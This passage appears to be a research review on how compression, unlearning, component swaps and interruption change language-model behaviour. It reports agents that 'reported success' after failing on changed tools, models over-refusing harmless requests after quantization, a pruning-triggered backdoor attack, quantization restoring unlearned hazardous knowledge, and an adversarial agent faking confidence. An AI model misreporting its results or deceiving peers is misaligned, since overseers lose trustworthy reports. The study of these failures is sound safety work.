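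This shows that refusal can be separated from other abilities, but accidental damage is unlikely to separate them as cleanly. Losing a random 3% of the weights would remove only about 3% of those that matter for refusal. Routine pruning may be riskier, because a method that judges weights by their effect on ordinary text does not specifically protect the ones that matter for refusal.

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, got a different result with LLaVA, a model that reads images as well as text. They identified the 30 parts that seemed most important for refusal and pruned half the weights in them. The model then gave a coherent refusal to 32.5% of harmful requests, down from 39.0%. But pruning 30 random parts lowered the rate almost as much, to 32.6%, and pruning the 51 parts that had seemed unimportant lowered it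 further, to 27.7%. They conclude that refusal depends on a pathway spread over many middle layers.

The two findings are compatible. Wei's group selected individual weights, whereas the LLaVA experiment used a general pruning method inside large parts, which may have spared the few weights that refusal depends on. The random comparison is also weaker than it looks, because if the random sets came from all 81 parts, about 11 of the 30 parts in each set would also have been on the "important" list.

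In mixture-of-experts models, some experts matter more for refusal than others, but refusal doesn't seem to depend on only a few of them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a way to improve safety by retraining selected experts. The method worked best with about 10–15% of the experts in each layer. Including more hurt general performance and made the models refuse more harmless requests. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied three such models and found that individual experts accounted for only about half of the effect measured in whole layers.

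### Refusal after quantization

For *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by more than 10 points while the measured quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. Four of the nine were:

| Model | 4-bit method | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
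|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights, accounted for seven of the nine cases. With Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on home computers, refusal changed by no more than 2.7 points in any of the six models, according to an AI judge. The effect on safety therefore doesn't depend on the number of bits alone.

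Looking inside the models didn't explain the difference. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 39% more rounding error than other neurons, but this was also true in models that kept refusing.

Another candidate is the refusal direction, a pattern of activations that helps determine whether a model refuses. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that quantization hardly moved this direction but pruning shifted it a lot, and proposed that this is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. In Kadadekar's experiment, however, the direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to the original in every quantized model tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

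In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether any disturbance as large as the rounding error from quantization would have had the same effect. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. On a test of how easily refusals can be overcome, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, complying with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) instead of 45.0%. The third model showed no significant change.

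Kaya then scaled the rounding error up, scaled it down and reversed it. The altered models had weights W + aE, where W is the original weights, E is the rounding error, and a = 1 reproduces ordinary quantization. For Llama, half the error (a = 0.5) reduced compliance by 5.8 points, and the reversed error (a = −1) raised it by 3.7, though that last figure alone could be chance. Six random errors of the same size changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1.

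So the direction of the change came mostly from the particular rounding error, rather than from a general tendency of the model to become more or less safe when disturbed. This makes sense if refusals are often close decisions. A rounding error stays the same for every request, so it can push many borderline decisions the same way instead of causing flips that cancel out. With half the error, Llama's ability to predict text was almost unchanged, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the shift.

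This may also explain why studies disagree about the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points with GPTQ and AWQ. In Kaya's test, the AWQ version showed no significant change and the GPTQ version complied slightly less often. The two studies used different prompts and conversion software, so a safety result for one 4-bit file is weak evidence about another file of the same model.

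### Counting refusals

Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which is unreliable. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) checked such a detector against human labels and found that it caught only a third of the refusals in the sample, although the sample was deliberately chosen to include some known problem cases. For example, the detector missed refusals from one family of models that wrote curly apostrophes because it searched for straight ones.

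A refusal detector that misses the same share of refusals before and after quantization can only make a change look smaller, but if quantization alters how a model words its refusals, the detector can show a change that never happened. Across eight small models, a corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals after 4-bit quantization. Calibration against human labels reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. The remaining point presumably consists of replies that neither refused nor helped.

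Automated scoring can also miss a loss of safety behaviour. In the test where an AI judge found a 6-point increase in Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies, Kaya's own labels gave an increase of 19 points, with a wide margin of error. The judge tended to mark replies as harmless when they reached the length limit just as they began to comply with a harmful request.

A badly damaged model may even look safer because it can no longer write a useful answer. Elluru and colleagues separated the two cases by scoring LLaVA's replies for coherence as well as safety:

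| LLaVA version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The model with half of its weights pruned complied less often than the original, but only because more than a fifth of its replies made no sense. *QuantiBias* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model stored in about 2.3 bits per weight. In one test that asked it to continue a stereotyped article, 53% of its answers just repeated the opening.

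### When compression leaves safety alone or improves it

The best evidence that compression can be harmless comes from human raters. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists judge replies to 1,067 difficult questions. They rated 90.6% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's replies as safe, and 90.8% after 4-bit quantization using the QUIK method. After 2-bit quantization using a different method, 78.8% were rated safe. Unsafe replies nearly doubled, and gibberish or repetitive replies rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

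QUIK isn't a safe choice for every model, though. When an AI judge scored the replies, QUIK was the best of three 4-bit methods for Llama and the worst for Mistral 7B.

More refusals aren't always an improvement either. Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. It had become more likely to refuse requests with that wording, without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

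Compression can improve safety when engineers design it to. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a quantization method that restores refusals a model has lost during fine-tuning (further training for a specific use). *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) does something similar with pruning. In that study, removing 3% of the weights in a single pass made the model somewhat safer but cut its usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. Choosing the weights in several rounds gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also exploit pruning by building a model that misbehaves only after it is pruned.

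### Removing knowledge on purpose

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model lose specific knowledge, such as private data or dangerous technical information, and keep everything else. Its side effects are uneven too, and fall mostly on related subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from a model with 7 billion weights. The model kept its general knowledge of biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, which they had not meant to remove.

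Knowledge targeted by unlearning may also still be in the model's weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so unlearning had mostly made the facts harder to access.

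Quantization can bring such knowledge back by accident. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that change each weight only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. At full precision the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and after 4-bit quantization they retained 83%. Quantization rounds the weights, which can erase such small changes. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.033 to 0.036 and the allowed values are multiples of 0.02, both round to 0.04. Anyone who compresses a model after unlearning therefore needs to repeat the unlearning tests on the compressed version.

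## What happens when one component is replaced and the rest stays?

Replacing a component often breaks things that used to work, even when the new component is better on average, because the other parts depended on behaviors of the old one, many of which nobody had written down.

### Why a better part can make a system worse

A learned component has no complete specification for an engineer to match when replacing it, as a bolt has its length and thread. Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that people use machine learning where they can't express the desired behaviour as ordinary program logic. The documentation may give the component's input format and average accuracy, but it won't cover how the component scores every doubtful case. Engineers adjust the surrounding parts until the whole system works, and so come to depend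 on behaviour they may not know about.

If one of a model's inputs changes, retraining may change how the model uses all the others. Sculley's group at Google calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Some dependencies are also hidden from a component's owners. For example, another team may be reading its output from a log file.

Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 1, and a filter accepts those that score above 0.8. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05:

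| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of correct answers | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average score of wrong answers | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correct answers that the filter accepts | 98% | 16% |

The new model is more accurate, because its scores separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would accept nearly all the correct answers and almost none of the wrong ones, but at 0.8 it rejects 84% of the correct ones. The software reports no error, because a score such as 0.75 is valid even though it is below the threshold.

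Real language models can change in a similar way when they act as judges. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant passages were to search queries and compared the grades with human ones, changing the model but not the instructions. On one collection, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under a simple prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under a rubric of separate questions.

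Newer Gemini models got some judgments wrong that older ones had got right. Under the rubric, a third of these errors came from grading slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant. Another Gemini model identified this cause, though the researchers checked 50 cases by hand.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for image classifiers and defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. Other researchers divide by only the cases the old model got right, which gives a higher figure.

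Yan's group compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the images correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If each network was right in half of those disagreements, switching from one to the other would cause 5.2% negative flips, which are images the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the networks' mistakes were independent, the rate would be 0.783 × 0.217 = 17%, so they shared many of their mistakes but not all.

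Pruned models also disagree with their originals, but a new version of a language model can differ much more. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this for several families of small open models:

| Update and test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's correct answers | Lost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3, multiple choice | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
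| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2, multiple choice | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3, school maths | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3, competition maths | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, programming | +2.2 | 257 | 26 (10.1%) |

The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many correct answers a model loses. *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of language model updates, found more of these losses when the gain was small, but Gemma lost about a quarter of its correct multiple-choice answers despite a large gain.

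Close decisions explain only some of these flips. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, random pairs of one flipped and one retained multiple-choice answer showed that the old model had been less confident about the flipped one 81% of the time. On a programming test the figure was 45%, slightly below chance. Compression slightly changes a model's existing weights, whereas a new version may have learned to solve a problem differently.

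Most of these changes are consistent across repeated runs rather than random. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Qwen3 was 2.8 points more accurate overall, but it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was 90 percentage points, for example from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. Qwen3 was worse at law and better at physics, economics and psychology.

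Adding a component can also cause new failures. *The Regression Tax* (2026) reports 18 experiments in which agents received libraries of skills. The agents solved 553 tasks that they had failed without the libraries, but failed 324 that they had solved without them. Every library led to at least one new failure. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these changes would probably have happened anyway.

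### Changing an agent's model or tools

Operators sometimes switch an agent to a cheaper or stronger model partway through a series of related tasks, so the new model works from a history that the old one wrote. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested such switches on shopping, travel planning and web search, using pairs of models that included two Qwen models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights.

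The smaller model completed an average of 28.6% of the remaining tasks after taking over from the larger one, while the larger model completed 23.7% after taking over from the smaller one. This is partly because the larger model made fewer mistakes early on. But across the model pairs, the direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. The new model also picked up habits from the history. In the shopping tasks, the larger model mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the smaller one did.

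Summarizing the history before the switch reduced this copying. It also raised the larger model's score to 29.9% but lowered the smaller model's to 14.7%, so whether a summary helps depends on which model wrote the history.

Notes can cause the same problem. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had a Llama model and a Qwen model answer questions from each other's notes. One model was 9.9 points more accurate with the other's notes than with its own, while the other was 13.3 points less accurate. When both models stored facts in a fixed format, switching the writer made almost no difference. A fixed format is the closest thing here to a specification, but it can hold only the types of fact its designer planned for.

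The agent can also stay the same while a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed tools without telling the agents. Agents with experience of the old tool failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated their earlier commands, even when the tool's description showed the change, and then reported success. Telling the agents about the update barely helped.

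### When only the surrounding software changes

The three bugs that Anthropic described in September 2025 made its models' answers worse, although the weights stayed the same. All three were in the software that runs the models.

| Bug | What it did | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sent requests to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% at the worst hour |
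| Corrupted output | Made very unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Faulty word selection | Sometimes lost the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, from late August | Not published |

About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This share can be much higher than 0.8% because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

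The misrouting got much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they balanced load between servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change.

An older workaround had been hiding the word-selection bug. Anthropic's models run across many chips, which must all identify the same token as most probable. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 because this token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Removing the workaround exposed the bug, a faulty shortcut for finding the top tokens, and Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact search.

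Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. The benchmarks were too noisy to reveal the problem. For example, if misrouting made a request 10 percentage points more likely to fail, the average success rate would fall by only 0.08 points if 0.8% of requests were misrouted and by 1.6 points if 16% were. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

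A component can be as small as one sentence in the instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the length of its messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and found that this line had lowered performance on one test by 3%. They removed the line four days after its release.

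### One faulty member in a group of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, so one bad replacement can mislead the others. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six such systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines.

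| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others that also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All the agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The agent in charge of the hierarchical systems saw several versions of an answer and could reject a bad one, whereas the agents after the faulty one in the linear systems had only its work to build on.

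The structures probably matter less than the table suggests. Faulty agents reduced performance most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems did only programming, while both hierarchical systems did all four types of task. The faulty agent's role also varied, since it wrote the code in the linear systems but was one of two debaters in one of the hierarchical systems. Inserted errors sometimes improved the result, perhaps because they led to more checking.

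Groups of agents can try to protect themselves from faulty members by giving more weight to confident ones, as *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposed, but this can fail badly if a faulty member reports high confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed to be completely certain. When every agent could exchange answers with every other, the group's average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69.0% before the exchange to 14.3% after it. With fewer connections, it fell to between 20% and 37%.

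Lee's group then had each agent score the answers it received and ignore up to three of the lowest-scoring ones. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%. The common-sense test had only 30 questions, but the method also worked on 100 maths problems. The method takes more computation because each agent makes two extra calls to its model per round. With seven agents and three rounds, the total is 49 calls instead of seven.

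A damaged model can give wrong answers with high confidence, as Gemma did without its critical neurons, so an accidental fault can resemble an adversary that misreports its confidence.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

Engineers can keep a list of cases that the old component handled correctly and run the replacement on each of them, but one run per case isn't enough. When Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, a single run missed 179 of the 425 questions on which performance had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged as changed showed no reliable change. Three runs per question would have given fairly reliable results. Even a component that passes all of 300 randomly chosen cases could still fail about 1% of the time.

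A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. This limits the damage from a severe fault, but a rare fault can easily go unnoticed. If 1% of requests go to the new version and a bug affects 0.8% of those, only 80 requests in a million go wrong. Anthropic now plans to add waiting periods and more gradual releases for changes that might make Claude Code less capable.

Running two versions side by side can also cause problems. Many agents search their records with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Goyal and Ray found that upgrading this model for all the records raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but upgrading it for only half of them raised it by 5.0 points. Both versions produced lists of the same length, so the software would not have flagged the mixture.

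Rolling back to the old version is often the quickest repair, and it ended Anthropic's output corruption. But it doesn't undo what the new version has already written. In Goyal and Ray's tests, rewriting inherited notes without the original records never brought accuracy up to 90% of what the new model reached with fresh notes. Rewriting them with the original records did so in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

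Rolling back also loses the new version's improvements. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with relevance grades, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the judgments from right to wrong, but moving back turned 21.8% from right to wrong.

Sheng and Lu tried a partial rollback, sending the old model the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to flip. In the three cases they reported, the best warning signal caught about 30–40% of the negative flips. Only one case had a clear net gain, of about three more correct answers on a 164-problem test (1.8 points).

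### Training the replacement to be compatible

Developers can also train the new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ Σ (α + β c) D

For each training example, D measures how far the new model's output is from the old model's, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The settings λ, α and β control the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one on examples the old model got right.

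This cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% for two image classifiers of the same design, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks in both the old and the new version lowered the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights.

For language models, *MUSCLE* trains a small add-on that reduces negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The add-on reduced them by about 40% in one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and it works best when the two versions perform similarly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies classifiers that gain new categories, where even answers the old model gave with high confidence can flip.

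These methods require control over how the new model is trained, which people who use another company's model usually don't have. They can keep using a frozen version until they have tested the new one, as Sculley and colleagues suggest for signals that come from other systems. But a frozen version goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain it alongside the new one.

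## What happens when a model is cut off in the middle of its reasoning?

A model that has to stop partway through its reasoning can usually still give an answer, and on maths and programming problems the answer is generally better the later the model stops. Models do worse when someone tells them to hurry or changes the question while they are working on it.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

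Some procedures have a usable answer at every step. One way to find √2 is to start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, close to the true value of about 1.414214. Stopping early only makes the answer less accurate.

To multiply 47 by 36 using long multiplication as schools teach it, a pupil works out 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 30 = 1,410, and adds them to get 1,692. A pupil who has to stop after the first step has 282, which is useless as an estimate. Doing the steps in the opposite order would leave 1,410, which is roughly right. How useful an interrupted calculation is therefore depends on how it was organised as well as how much of it was finished.

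Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the name "anytime algorithms" for procedures like the one for √2. Such an algorithm can pause and resume with almost no overhead, returns some answer whenever it stops, and gives better answers the longer it runs. Their example is a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot has more time for some than for others. If the robot can see an object for only nine seconds, a method that produces nothing until it has run for ten gives no identification, whereas an anytime method gives a less certain one. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys the harder problem of controlling a system built from several such algorithms.

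It isn't obvious whether a reasoning model works like this. Its unfinished reasoning may contain a good tentative answer, half a calculation, or a wrong approach it would later have dropped.

### How to interrupt a model

Wu and colleagues first let a model M answer a question q normally and recorded its reasoning r, which was T tokens long. They then kept only the first part of the reasoning, a share X of the whole, added an interrupting message i, and let the model continue:

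M(q, first XT tokens of r, i) → (r′, a′)

Here r′ is any further reasoning and a′ is the new answer. They measured how often a′ was correct and how many tokens the model produced after the interruption. If a model is an anytime algorithm, its accuracy should never fall as X grows.

They interrupted at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the reasoning, in three ways:

| Interruption | What the researchers added |
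|---|---|
| Stop now | A marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by the opening of the answer |
| Hurry up | A sentence noting that the user wants an answer as soon as possible |
| New information | A correction to the question |

The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The problems covered school maths, competition maths (AIME) and programming. GPT-OSS takes more than six minutes on an average programming problem, which is long enough for a user to want to step in.

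### Stopping at once

When the models had to stop reasoning at once, they generally gave better answers the later they were stopped, almost like anytime algorithms. Magistral did slightly better on programming when it was stopped late than when it finished. On AIME, stopping early made almost no difference on the problems that needed the least reasoning. It did the most harm on those that needed a moderate amount, because the models often failed the ones that needed the most anyway.

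Some of this robustness is misleading, because the models didn't always stop reasoning. On harder tasks they often continued inside the answer, which could then be up to ten times its normal length. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Making the model start directly with the answer shortened its replies to maths problems but also made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming tasks, where models moved their reasoning into comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores.

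The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. The model gave Caroline's age as 12, then worked through the problem and got 24, the correct answer. Software that reads only the first answer would have recorded 12.

Leakage varies a lot between models. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found signs of it after nearly half of the early stops in Qwen3.5-4B and almost none in GPT-OSS-20B. They looked for stray reasoning markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed continued reasoning that contained neither. Wu and colleagues measured length instead and found some leakage in GPT-OSS-20B.

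### When more reasoning makes an answer worse

Nguyen and colleagues stopped models at random points and had them answer eight times from each point. Average accuracy rose with more reasoning, but answers to individual questions went from right to wrong more often than random sampling would explain. The average drop in accuracy between an earlier stop and a later one was only 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would produce, though the excess reached 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B on a test of common misconceptions. On one of those questions, the model first accepted two of the options, then thought of a possible exception involving trade secrets and rejected one. Its accuracy then fell and never recovered.

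Cutting a model's reasoning short can make it less accurate than if it hadn't reasoned at all. On two tests of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 52.4% without reasoning and 56.9% with full reasoning, but about 46% when either of two automatic methods cut its reasoning short. These methods stop a model when it seems confident enough, so badly chosen stopping points may partly explain the lower scores.

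Reading the reasoning isn't a reliable way to choose a safe moment to stop. Nguyen and colleagues examined a few cases in which the answer kept switching between right and wrong. In about 40% of the switches, the tentative answer written in the reasoning hadn't changed.

### Asking a model to hurry

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally reasoned less after a request to hurry, while Magistral hardly changed. When the request came 90% of the way through the reasoning, models sometimes used more tokens than they would have needed to finish, because they spent some discussing the request.

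Asking a model to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but it lowered accuracy by up to 30% on competition maths and programming. The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which a model ends its reasoning almost immediately, using less than 1% of its remaining tokens. By their count, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the request came at the 30% point. They attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to it.

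GPT-OSS-20B panicked at these rates:

| Point of interruption | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The same request can have very different effects. When it came 30% of the way through the model's reasoning on competition maths problems, the model stopped reasoning almost at once in about three runs out of ten and continued in the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was no steadier and did so in 52.8% of cases in a similar comparison.

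In one problem, a lottery draws four numbers out of ten, and a player who matches at least two wins a prize. The task is to find the probability that a prizewinner has matched all four. GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of the possible draws win a prize. Only one of them matches all four, so the answer is 1/115. The model was checking its count when it was told to hurry. It stopped and wrote out a neat solution that included the correct 115 but gave the final result as 1/105, with nothing in the layout or tone to warn a reader about the slip.

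Prompting a model to reason briefly can make the problem worse. Wu and colleagues tested Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks for very short reasoning steps. When Qwen3-8B was interrupted 30% of the way through its reasoning on competition maths problems, its rate of "panic" was 13.1% with Chain of Draft and 3.8% without it.

### Changing the question

To test how models handle new information, the researchers altered each problem, then corrected it back to the original partway through the model's reasoning. One original problem asks for the greatest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 and a third side of whole-number length. The model first saw a version that had two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length, and asked for the smallest perimeter. Models that saw only the altered problems almost never gave the original answers, so they weren't just remembering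 them from training.

Corrections lowered accuracy by up to 60%, and late ones did the most damage. A hard stop, by contrast, does less damage the later it comes. The reasoning already done helps a model answer the original question but gets in the way once the question has changed. Larger models may handle late changes better. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that large web-browsing agents did best with late changes, while smaller ones did worse.

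About 80% of the errors after a correction at the 30% point came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model treated the correction as possibly wrong and carried on with the old problem, despite being told that corrections might come. This was more common in maths than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS.

Doubt can also be useful. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models expressed doubt more often just after text, some of it misleading, was inserted into their reasoning. The rate returned to normal within about five sentences. Expressions of doubt were slightly more common in runs that ended with the right answer. A model therefore needs to doubt corrupted reasoning but accept genuine corrections, which is difficult when both appear in the middle of its own text.

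Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with "prompt guidance", a few sentences added after the correction in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." For the main models, this eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems, and a reworded version worked about as well. It only reduced the loss on competition maths and programming, and Qwen3 remained particularly fragile in programming. Two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, also stayed below their normal accuracy.

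With guidance, continuing after a correction usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again. But the sentences added as guidance only state that the correction is genuine, so software that inserted them automatically would also label a forged correction as genuine.

These experiments used open-weight models because companies that sell access to closed ones don't let outsiders edit the reasoning. To approximate the test on a closed model, the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's own reasoning and had it write its thoughts in the answer. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model was also much less capable in this mode, so this is weak evidence about how it normally behaves. The interruptions were also simulated. To interrupt at 30%, the researchers had to know the full length of the reasoning, whereas a real user interrupts at an arbitrary moment and may do so several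 times. The exact position of the cut seems unimportant, though, because waiting for the end of a paragraph made little difference with Qwen3-8B.

### Interrupting a voice agent

People constantly interrupt each other in speech, so voice agents often have to handle interruptions. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests what these agents say after an interruption. In its artificial customer-service conversations, the agent works through a fixed series of steps and the user cuts in mid-sentence to add a detail, show impatience, correct something, change the subject, object, or just say "mm-hm".

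An AI judge scored 27 model configurations on 428 interruptions. It judged whether each reply moved the task forward better than GPT-4o Audio's reply, then checked whether the reply met every requirement for recovering from that interruption. After "mm-hm", for example, the agent should continue from the exact word where it stopped.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on had the best recovery score, at 70.4%. GPT Realtime 2 was best at moving the task forward, with the judge preferring its reply 72.8% of the time, but it recovered properly in only 62.4% of cases.

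The simplest interruption, "mm-hm", caused some of the worst results. OpenAI's models continued correctly after it 7–31% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did so 62–68% of the time, but the newer Gemini 3 models only 13–32%, so newer models don't necessarily recover better. The requirement is strict, since many users would forgive an agent that repeated a few words, but in one example the agent also jumped to a different step of the task. Salimi and colleagues think that models have had too little training on these situations and that the skill isn't inherently difficult.

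### Training models to be interruptible

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model only for the answer it gives at the end, so it has no particular reason to keep its unfinished reasoning usable. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, changed the reward. They cut each piece of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, had the model answer from each part, and combined the results:

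reward = P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄

Here r is the average score of the answers at each cut, and P is the weight given to that cut. If all four weights are 0.25, a model that has the right answer from token 3,000 onwards gets a reward of 0.75, while one that reaches it only at token 7,000 gets 0.25. Ordinary training would give both the same reward.

They tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion weights and averaged its accuracy over five sets of maths problems:

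| Training | Average over 32 stopping points | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded only at the last cut | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded equally at all four cuts | 46.0% | 52.5% |

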